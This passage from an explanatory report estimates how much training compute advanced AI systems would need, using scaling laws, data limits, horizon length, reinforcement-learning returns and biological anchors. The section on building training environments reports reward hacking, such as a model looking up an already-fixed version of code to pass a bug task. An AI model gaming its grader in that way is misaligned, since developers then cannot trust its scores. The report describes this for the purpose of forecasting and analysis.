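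These successes all depend on keeping the method fixed. The exponent of 0.177 happens to match the value of κ in the corrected Chinchilla fit, but Bu and colleagues measured 0.091 in a set of their own models. A better method can also shift the entire curve. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, reports that on one set of held-out text, Magic's method reaches the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with 127 times less compute, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra with 15 times less. A developer can use a scaling law to predict what a bigger run of today's method will achieve, but anyone forecasting ten years ahead also has to guess how far methods will improve.

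### Whether there is enough data

The example uses 2×10^14 (200 trillion) tokens, four times as many as MAI-Base-2 processed. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate accounts for low-quality text and repeated training on the same text. The example would use two-thirds of the central estimate, so enough text probably exists, though a single developer may not be able to collect that much.

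Larger versions of the example would run short of text. A budget of 10^29 FLOP would require almost twice the central estimate of the supply, and a model with 10^14 parameters would require nearly seven times that estimate. Using more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule makes the shortage worse. At MAI-Base-2's 625 tokens per active parameter, a run of 1.2×10^28 FLOP would have only 1.8 trillion active parameters but would need 1.1×10^15 tokens, just above the top of the interval. A developer short of text could instead train a larger model on fewer tokens, but that model would cost more to run. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists data among the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow progress before 2030.

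Images, audio and video would add a great deal of data. Another 2024 analysis by Epoch AI put the total available by 2030, including text and repetition, at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Even the low end is twice what the example needs. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens of text a second of video is worth. Video shows how objects move and how people behave, which would help a robot, but it may do less for a system that writes software or plans a business.

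Synthetic data, which a model generates for training, works best as a replacement for human text when something other than the model can check the result. A program can run code or verify a proof, so a developer can generate many attempts, keep the correct ones and train on solutions that no person wrote. Models can also rewrite existing documents as explanations or exercises, which gets more use out of scarce text. But models cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, and developers have no quick way to check whether a plan for running a company would work.

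Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rarer features of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the original data and adding the synthetic data to it. Developers can usually do this, so collapse seems a smaller worry than the lack of checks in many fields. Models can also get strong results at present sizes without synthetic data. Microsoft used none in MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining, according to The Stack.

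Generating data also takes compute. If a model of the same size writes the text and the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token requires 20N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on. If all the example's data were generated this way, the total would rise from 1.2×10^28 to 5.2×10^28 FLOP. A smaller generator or a higher acceptance rate would reduce the total.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

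Even an accurate forecast of loss is not enough to predict which abilities a model will have. Some test scores do follow smooth curves. Bu and colleagues could extrapolate accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models did steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and nothing in the loss curve indicated that this would happen.

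In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

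In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. The measurements come from a small set of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration could be an artefact. If it is real, a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong about loss, even before trying to predict abilities.

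Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this omission matters for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models. If it does, a forecast based on loss would miss roughly half of recent progress.

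No one knows how low the loss can go, or how much the last reductions would improve a model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses, along with the fact that it is detached from practical tests. Microsoft's formula implies that a training run of 1.2×10^28 FLOP would reach a loss of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for MAI-Base-2. Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to use loss to estimate when a model could do human-level work, but there is no established method for determining whether a model with a loss of 0.73 could run a research programme or foresee the consequences of resisting shutdown.

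## Deciding whether long tasks need long training

So far the example assumes that the model learns from each token separately, by comparing its prediction with the right answer and adjusting. An APS system would also have to carry out projects whose success nobody can judge for weeks. If it can only learn to do that by practising such projects, training could take several orders of magnitude more compute. According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the 2020 forecast.

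### Horizon length as a multiplier

Cotra defined horizon length as the amount of data it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, illustrates the idea with a broom and a company. Someone balancing a broom on one end sees within a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was right. (The research group METR's "time horizon" is something else: the length of task that a finished model can complete.)

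When feedback is delayed, a model needs more compute to learn each lesson. Suppose a model spends 100,000 tokens on a programming project, and a program then marks the result as a pass or a fail. Predicting 100,000 tokens of ordinary text would have given the model 100,000 corrections, each for a particular prediction. For the project, it gets a single mark that doesn't show which of its many decisions mattered. Training can identify those decisions only by comparing many attempts, and if the project lasts weeks, every attempt uses weeks' worth of tokens.

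The example can include this cost as a multiplier, h, on training compute:

C = 6·h·m·N²

Here m is the number of tokens per parameter in ordinary pretraining, which is 20 in the example. The multiplier h is the average number of tokens the model must process, over the whole run, to learn as much as it would from one token of text prediction. With h = 1, the formula gives the same 120N² as before. Solving for N gives N = √(C/(6hm)), so for a fixed compute budget, model size is inversely proportional to the square root of h.

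| h | C for N = 10^13 (FLOP) | Time on a million H100s | Affordable N with 1.2×10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2×10^28 | about 9 months | 10^13 |
| 10 | 1.2×10^29 | about 8 years | 3.2×10^12 |
| 1,000 | 1.2×10^31 | about 770 years | 3.2×10^11 |

Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds and spread 65% of the forecast's weight over three ranges, all for a network far larger than the example's:

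| Range | Subjective seconds | In human time | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |

At about five tokens per subjective second, h = 1,000 means an average wait of just over three minutes, which is still in Cotra's short range. If the whole run consisted of 12-day tasks, h would be about five million and the example would need 6×10^34 FLOP.

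Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how a longer horizon affects these relationships. Their model named handwritten digits and got an immediate reward for each right answer. They changed the learning algorithm to also credit each reward to earlier answers, over a window of 1 to 256 steps. This extra credit was noise, because earlier answers had no effect on later digits. A longer window mostly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, in the relationship between the compute budget and the best model size. This matches the formula's assumption that h raises the compute needed at every scale, but the best N still grows as the square root of C.

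Hilton and colleagues also studied video games, where the best model for a given amount of compute was smaller than in text or image generation, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They suspect the games' longer horizons are the reason. But the digit task involves no planning, and 256 steps is very short compared with a project that lasts weeks. The experiment is evidence about how much training it takes to learn from delayed feedback, but it doesn't show how much an APS system needs to learn that way.

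### How much long practice a system needs

Developers pretrain on text and then add practice on long tasks, so h is an average. If a developer adds f long tasks for every token of pretraining and each task takes L tokens, h = 1 + f×L, and most of the dispute is about f.

Those who expect a large f think that planning over months is a separate skill. A system has to notice in week six that a decision from week one was a mistake, or keep track of a goal through a dozen interruptions, and training on short tasks never penalizes it for failing to do so. Cotra's own main reason was that long training might be how a system acquires the ability to learn very new things efficiently. Humans have this ability, since brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah now build rockets and run companies. A system without it would need separate practice for each unfamiliar situation.

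By the 2023 dialogue, Cotra had moved much of the way towards Kokotajlo's view, and said that short-horizon language models plus tinkering now looked like the default route. Cotra still thought that models were well below humans at in-context learning, the ability to learn something new from the material in front of them without further training, and so expected that more scale, or more work on adapting the models, would be needed than Kokotajlo did.

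In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo argues that a large amount of short-task training plus a little long-task training will work, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. As an illustration, Kokotajlo pairs 100 trillion data points of short prediction with 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each, "or less". The long tasks are only a millionth of the data points, but they take a large part of the compute. At five tokens per second, they come to 5×10^14 tokens, two and a half times as many as the example's pretraining. Adding them to the example would raise h to 3.5 and C to 4.2×10^28 FLOP, or somewhat more if reinforcement learning takes 10N FLOP per token. That is an increase of half an order of magnitude, compared with almost seven if every data point had to be a 12-day task.

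The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo later founded, supports this view in its post *Beyond the Last Horizon*, noting that humans learn long tasks from few examples. A 40-year career has room for only eight five-year projects in a row, so nobody learns to run one by comparing thousands of attempts. People must get most of the skill from shorter work, where they learn to divide up a problem, check progress and change course. If the same skills let a model move from tasks that take hours to tasks that take months, f can be tiny.

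The human example is weaker than it looks because humans already have the ability that Cotra worried about, and evolution may have needed a very long training run to produce it. The argument shows that some learners don't need long practice to do long tasks. Whether language models are among them is an empirical question.

Erdil doubts that anyone can use this kind of calculation to predict a date. In Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines*, a March 2025 conversation with Matthew Barnett, Erdil argued that agency was lagging behind reasoning and showed no clear trend to extrapolate. One of Erdil's examples was a puzzle in which a password is in one of several numbered files, and opening a file costs a dollar. The model is told that if any file is empty, all the lower-numbered ones are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random.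 The puzzle takes only a few steps, so Erdil treats poor agency and poor memory over long stretches as separate problems.

Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of records of models making and carrying out plans would easily be enough to fix this. Nobody has those records or knows how expensive they would be to generate. Barnett replied that developers could record people at work, train a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeds, and then use reinforcement learning on its successful attempts. Erdil agreed that this was probably the most promising approach.

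In the example, training on a trillion tokens would take 6×10^25 FLOP, half a percent of the total. So Erdil's pessimism implies a delay while researchers work out how to produce the data, rather than a large h. No formula for training compute can capture that delay.

### What reinforcement learning returns for its compute

Since 2024 developers have trained language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 how much this training achieves per unit of compute, using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The estimate goes in three steps:

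1. Giving o1 100 times more compute at inference raised its score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%.
2. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more.
3. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Matching such a jump takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore about a million times more reinforcement learning.

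The early gains required little extra compute because developers began with so little reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total. A chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025 Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In the example, that step would raise h from about 2 to 11 and, on Ord's slope, add around 16 percentage points on an exam like AIME.

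These numbers are rough because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its o1 charts, AIME is a single test with a maximum score, and step 3 multiplies several guesses together. The slope also describes particular training methods, which have since improved. Ord expected gains that took little extra compute to end soon after GPT-5. But Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models with equal loss suggests that something other than better text prediction, perhaps reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, has kept contributing to gains.

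Researchers have begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning as they did to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/x)^B)

- x is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
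- B sets how steep the middle of the curve is.

The ceiling applies to one method on held-out tasks of the kind the model trained on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most runs stop well short of it, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Both curves predict mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and coding and planning scores less reliably. By comparison, Bu and colleagues extrapolated pretraining loss over a 130-fold range. Nobody can yet use the reinforcement learning curves to forecast how much of this training an APS system would need.

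Ord also notes that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as text prediction does. This is another form of the horizon problem, since a pass or fail mark after 10,000 tokens carries at most one bit. A few bits can still make a large difference if the model already has the necessary skills. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 low-level skills in models that work through a computer's command line. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning stayed rare, and those that had appeared together mostly still did, with a correlation of 0.83. The training seems mainly to have changed how the model chose and combined skills it already had. That fits Kokotajlo's view that a lot of pretraining followed by a little practice could be enough, but it might not be enough if managing a long project takes some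 skill that text doesn't teach.

### Whether skill at short tasks carries over

A simple calculation suggests that long tasks might need no special training, only better accuracy on single steps. If a single error ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing about 693.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument but also finds that a model given the plan and all the knowledge it needed still became less accurate as the steps went by, partly because seeing its own earlier mistakes made further ones more likely. Larger models had the same weakness. Letting the model reason before acting reduced the effect, so at least this failure has a remedy that doesn't require months of practice.

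Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, ran a more controlled test with small models that sorted, filtered and edited tables. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step workflows. It then completed all 20 test workflows with four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with sixteen. Training a fresh copy on only 50 complete examples of sixteen-step workflows raised its score at that length to 17 of 20. Hiding the tables that were irrelevant to the next step let the model trained on four-step workflows finish 18 of 20, so the irrelevant tables were a bigger problem than length itself.

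The result seems to support a small f, but the researchers showed the model the correct action at every step, which removes the delayed feedback that makes long tasks need so much training. They also chose which tables to hide, which a real agent would have to work out for itself. Size may also help, since a 27-billion-parameter model from a newer generation completed 16 of the 20 longest workflows without special training.

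Other experiments have tested larger jumps in length between training and test tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on tasks of at most 14 tool calls, meaning uses of outside software, and tested them on tasks of up to 28. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on the longer tasks, while one with 1.7 billion got worse late in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report successful transfer to tasks between 2 and 64 times longer than those used in training. Their agent runs inside a harness, a program that stores the long input outside the model and lets the model hand short pieces to copies of itself, so each copy handles only a short, familiar problem. The same model without the harness often scored higher on the short training tasks, but less of its improvement carried over to the longer ones. These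 longer tasks had longer inputs, up to about 4 million tokens, and could be divided neatly, unlike a business plan whose parts all depend on one early guess.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to real work. One pass through 1,700 programming tasks written by experts improved a model's results on six outside benchmarks, including one with tasks that last several hours, far longer than any it trained on. The training tasks gave partial credit for each requirement, so every attempt carried more information, which shortens the horizon in Cotra's sense. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 long office-style tasks with many tools and saw gains on two software-engineering benchmarks, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering.

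Training on full-length tasks from the start can even do harm. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts, and it learns nothing when all its attempts fail. *h1* (2025) therefore joins school mathematics problems into chains and lengthens them as the model improves, which in theory reduces training time from exponential in the length of the chain to polynomial. *Long-MDR* (2026) takes a similar approach with agents that search for evidence, after a run with a fixed limit of 75 turns got worse as training continued. But long episodes don't always do harm. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), they helped on tasks that span several apps, though they made training unstable on another benchmark.

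For tasks of up to several hours, the evidence favours Kokotajlo's side. Some practice on long tasks seems to help, and the amount can be small. For a system built on a pretrained language model, a central guess for h between 1 and 10 looks reasonable. But a three-month project takes more than a hundred times as many working hours as a four-hour one, and none of these experiments tested tasks nearly that long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists whether reliability on long tasks scales at all as an open question. Values of h in the thousands therefore still deserve some weight in a forecast.

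### How developers make long tasks

Even a small f requires someone to make a great many tasks. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build simulated environments, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program, in which a model can act and make mistakes safely. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model with a marking scheme. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

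At those prices Kokotajlo's 100 million data points look affordable. If each is one attempt and the model attempts every task 100 times, a developer needs a million tasks, for $200 million to $2 billion. Tasks that take 12 days would surely cost more to write and check, perhaps closer to the $20,000 that an unusually complex programming task costs now, which would bring the bill to $20 billion. With h = 1,000 the example would need about 400 times as many tasks as that, so the supply of tasks would probably stop a developer before the supply of chips did. (Long episodes also take calendar time, which is a separate limit.)

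Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which a programmer had already fixed it. Even when the model doesn't cheat, training can reward poor design, because only some of the programs that pass the tests are well designed. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, which rules out the projects furthest beyond its abilities.

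Simulations also tend to be too tidy. The post *some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* describes a practice server with a single broken part. An agent that learns to find that one fault may struggle in a company where a dozen services depend on each other and fail in different ways. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Echoverse*, likewise found that the depth of a simulated application's behaviour matters, and so does whether the application targets the interactions an agent fails.

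Mechanize, a company that Erdil and Barnett co-founded after their conversation, wants to create long tasks from existing software. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* calls this method "replication training". A model has to write a copy of an existing program, and a grader can automatically compare the two. This could supply many long projects that can be graded reliably. However, the model doesn't have to decide what to build, which is a large part of running a project.

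Recordings of people at work are closer to real long tasks. If a person produces about five tokens of usable record per second, collecting Erdil's trillion tokens would take roughly 28,000 person-years of work, which is expensive but possible for a large company. *KLong* (2026) splits long records into pieces that a model can process, trains on those, and then applies reinforcement learning with increasing time limits. However, recordings show what people did but rarely why. Skilled workers also avoid most of the mistakes that beginners make, so a model that imitates them gets few examples of how to recover. Nie and colleagues describe this mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those a beginner gets into as a central challenge for learning by imitation.

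The method that needs the least compute is decomposition, in which developers train a model on the parts of a long task separately. Zhang and colleagues generated easier practice problems using fake tools and fake replies written by copies of the model. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on these problems did 26.9% better on average on a set of hard tasks with long inputs, and used about half as many tokens. Feedback arrives quickly, so h stays near 1. But decomposition is worse at training the judgement that connects the parts, since a model can score well on every part of a bad plan.

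All three methods favour work that somebody can check soon and with little effort, and so do the benchmarks used to test the results. *The Horizon Gap* warns that training and evaluation may share this bias. An agent could then improve on both while staying bad at the slow, ambiguous projects that an APS system would have to manage.

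## Turning the inputs into a range of compute requirements

Multiplying one guess for each input gives a single total, such as the example's 1.2×10^28 FLOP, which looks far more certain than it is. Errors in the model size and the horizon multiplier could each move it by several OOMs. Forecasters therefore use a requirements distribution, which gives the probability that a given amount of training compute would be enough for the target system. They need this distribution to forecast a date, because if a developer can afford 10^29 FLOP in some year, a single best guess doesn't give the probability that 10^29 is enough.

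### Building a distribution

Taking logarithms turns the formula C = 6hmN² into a sum:

log C = log 6 + log h + log m + 2 log N

Suppose a forecaster centres the number of parameters N on 10^13, give or take one OOM (one standard deviation). The tokens per parameter, m, are 20 give or take 0.3 OOMs, and the horizon multiplier h is 3 give or take one OOM. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of log C is

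√((2×1)² + 0.3² + 1²) ≈ 2.3 OOMs.

The median is 3.6×10^28 FLOP, with an 80% range from about 5×10^25 to 3×10^31. Model size accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance because the formula squares it. In practice, forecasters draw thousands of random values by computer, which lets them enforce limits such as h being at least 1.

This range covers only the uncertainty within one method, and the method itself may be wrong. Suppose one method gives a requirement of 10^28 FLOP, another gives 10^36, and both seem equally likely to be right. A weighted mixture puts half the probability around each estimate, whereas averaging the exponents gives 10^32, which neither method supports.

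### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast is a mixture of this kind. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and architectures, and each "biological anchor" bases that estimate on a different biological quantity.

| Anchor | What determines the compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
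| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
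| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

(These are the figures in Cotra's own report. Epoch AI's summary, the basis for the earlier table of horizon ranges, gives slightly different medians and weights for the short and long horizons.)

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude because babies start with inborn knowledge that a network lacks, and because GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative. Human-made devices also tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

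The result was still so low that developers could nearly have reached it in 2020. Cotra argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built the system already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the training compute of DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and about 30% of the lifetime anchor's, whose median rose from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

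The three neural-network anchors use a formula much like the example's:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Training compute is F × H × KP^α, where F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and KP^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. Cotra centred F on 10^16 and P on 3×10^14, with α around 0.8. At roughly one data point per parameter, a nine-hour horizon gives 10^16 × 3.2×10^4 × 3×10^14, or about 10^35 FLOP, which is close to the medium-horizon median.

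Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight. She reasoned that evolution selected animals for quick learning over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model to learn as quickly could require equally slow feedback. She thought human feedback, breaking tasks into parts and transfer from shorter tasks could plausibly shorten the delay in feedback by two or three orders of magnitude, but were less likely to shorten it by the five or six needed to reach the short horizon.

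In a simple model of mixed training, the average horizon depends heavily on this judgement. Suppose a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. Cotra calculates that q = 0.8 gives an average horizon of 15 minutes and q = 0.2 gives 4.4 years.

Cotra gave the genome anchor little weight because it underestimates the cost of learning to learn. She estimated that training an ordinary network to pick up new video games as fast as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If the network had to learn only a genome's worth of parameters, training it would have cost little more than $2 million, and somebody would probably have done it.

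The evolution anchor multiplies the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP per second for all the animals alive at any time, which gives 10^41 FLOP. Cotra got the 10^25 figure by assuming 10^21 animals, each with about the processing power of a nematode worm. The last 10% of the probability goes to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little. Cotra thought 25% was defensible for this possibility but could not see a case for 50%, since AlphaStar had learned StarCraft II with less computation than evolution performed in one second.

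Adding the weights from the lowest anchor upward gives a cumulative 35% through the genome anchor and 65% through the medium horizon, so the overall median is near 10^35 FLOP. The median is fairly stable, since moving all of the long horizon's 15% to the short horizon lowers it by only about one order of magnitude. The low end of the distribution, which matters most for forecasts of the next few years, is much less stable because it depends almost entirely on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

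### What a trillion times more compute could build

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks readers to test Cotra's median against concrete projects. A "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, so that by 2020 a project on the scale of GPT-3 or AlphaStar can use 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo then describes five things that people might build:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It trains on the 30,000 games sold on Steam, for as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft, and also learns to predict text, images and video.
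- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10^17 parameters trained on 10^17 data points. People build programs out of calls to the model, then let whole "bureaucracies" of these calls compete over thousands of generations.
- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in simulation. It would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's evolution anchor, so the designers start from large-brained animals and reward intelligence directly, with food for solving puzzles.
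- Skunkworks searches for engineering designs by simulating enormous numbers of them in detail.
- Neuromorph simulates a roughly scanned brain, then tries ten billion variations for a simulated year each.

Kokotajlo estimated a 90% chance that at least one approach would produce transformative AI within five years, while Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Raising that probability to 80% would make Cotra's median date about ten years earlier, around 2040.

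The thought experiment provides compute but not the data to train on. A total of 10^17 data points is five times the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of all the text, images, audio and video available by 2030. OmegaStar and Crystal Nights avoid the shortage because games and simulations generate the training data, but what an agent learns in them might not carry over to the real world.

Another problem is that the projects all need something like 10^35 FLOP, so they don't directly show what 10^29 could do. Kokotajlo addressed this in a written exchange with Carlsmith about APS systems, arguing that 80% confidence at +12 OOMs implies roughly 40% at +6. Otherwise, the probability distribution would have to stay low until shortly before +12, rise steeply and then fall just as steeply, since only 20% is left for everything above. Someone with that distribution claims to know that 10^34 FLOP would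 probably be enough and 10^29 probably wouldn't, although nobody has experience with either amount.

Carlsmith reached a lower figure for +12 by considering the projects in turn:

1. Scaled-up models trained mainly on short tasks have a 35% chance of being enough.
2. If they aren't, longer training in games and simulations has a 40% chance, which adds 26 points.
3. If that fails too, everything else has a 10% chance, which adds 4 points.

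That makes the probability about 65% that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. Carlsmith put the probability for 10^29 FLOP at 25%, then subtracted five percentage points because developers would also need years of engineering, data collection and fundraising. This gave him about a 20% probability of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Both estimates assume that a developer could use the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP by then, including one or two orders of magnitude from better algorithms.

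| Compute that would be enough, with 2020 ideas | Kokotajlo's 80% case | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^29 FLOP (+6 OOMs) | 40% | 25% |
| 10^29 to 10^35 FLOP | 40% | 40% |
| More than 10^35 FLOP, or no amount | 20% | 35% |
| *APS systems by 2030* | *50%* | *20%* |

We can test the inference by assuming a normal distribution over the exponents. If 80% of the distribution is below +12, the share below +6 is 12% for a standard deviation of three OOMs, about 25% for four and 36% for five. It reaches 40% only at about five and a half. The weighted medians of Cotra's six anchors have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOMs, before counting the uncertainty within each anchor. A standard deviation of four or five therefore seems reasonable, which supports 25% to 36% at +6. Kokotajlo is right that a low probability at +6 would be overconfident, but his argument supports slightly less than 40%.

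Carlsmith's numbers pass the same test. They fit a curve with a standard deviation of 5.7 OOMs, slightly broader than Kokotajlo's, and a median of around 7×10^32 FLOP, compared with his 3×10^30. Carlsmith accepted something close to the inference that someone who starts from 80% at +12 OOMs should have 40% at +6, and Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a lower probability at +12 can have a much lower one at +6. Their real disagreement is about how far existing methods can scale.

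Carlsmith also worried that a trillion just sounds like a lot, and asked how the exercise would have gone in earlier decades, when a millionfold increase could have been equally impressive. Kokotajlo replied that nobody in 2010 had scaling trends to extrapolate, and that AI compute was then growing by one or two OOMs a decade, not five or six. An expert told about a giant language model at that time might have doubted that it could write grammatical English. This is a fair answer about forecasts made before about 2015, but it doesn't show how far the trends must continue before text prediction turns into planning.

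### The Direct Approach

In Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed deriving a compute requirement from loss, without using biology. They ask how much training a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a valuable piece of work, such as a scientific paper. If an expert judge can't tell the model's papers from human ones, the model can presumably do the work of writing them.

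Loss measures how far a model is from that point. Even a perfect imitator would be left with E, the floor in the scaling law. The rest, L − E, is the average evidence per token that a human-written text gives against the hypothesis that the model wrote it. An ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities can add up this evidence. Starting from even odds, the judge needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2, to become 90% sure. On average that takes

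k ≈ 2.2/(L − E) tokens.

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gap L − E is 0.16 for Chinchilla, so the judge needs about 14 tokens. For the example's model, which has 10^13 parameters and is trained on 2×10^14 tokens, the gap is 0.027, and the judge would need about 83 tokens, or a few sentences.

A text ten times longer takes about 400,000 times more compute, because the gap shrinks in proportion to compute^−0.178 and the compute needed therefore grows as k^5.6, where k is the length of the text. Fooling an ideal judge for 10,000 tokens would take around 5×10^39 FLOP. People are much worse judges, and if a human expert needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, the total falls to about 2×10^30 FLOP. This one guess about the skill of judges changes the estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude.

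Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as an upper bound because a model can do useful work without imitating people perfectly. Perfect imitation requires reproducing people's habits of phrasing and their mistakes as well as their reasoning. Chatbots can solve mathematics problems even though they often have a recognisable style. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train directly for results. Barnett's own distribution is therefore centred a few OOMs below the bound, at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and has a standard deviation of about three OOMs.

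The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the runs it was fitted to, E is the true floor, and enough data exists. If the true floor for human text is 0.05 below the fitted E, but loss still levels off at E, the judge will always succeed within about 44 tokens, however much compute the developer uses. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2×10^30 FLOP needs almost eight times the central estimate of the stock of public text.

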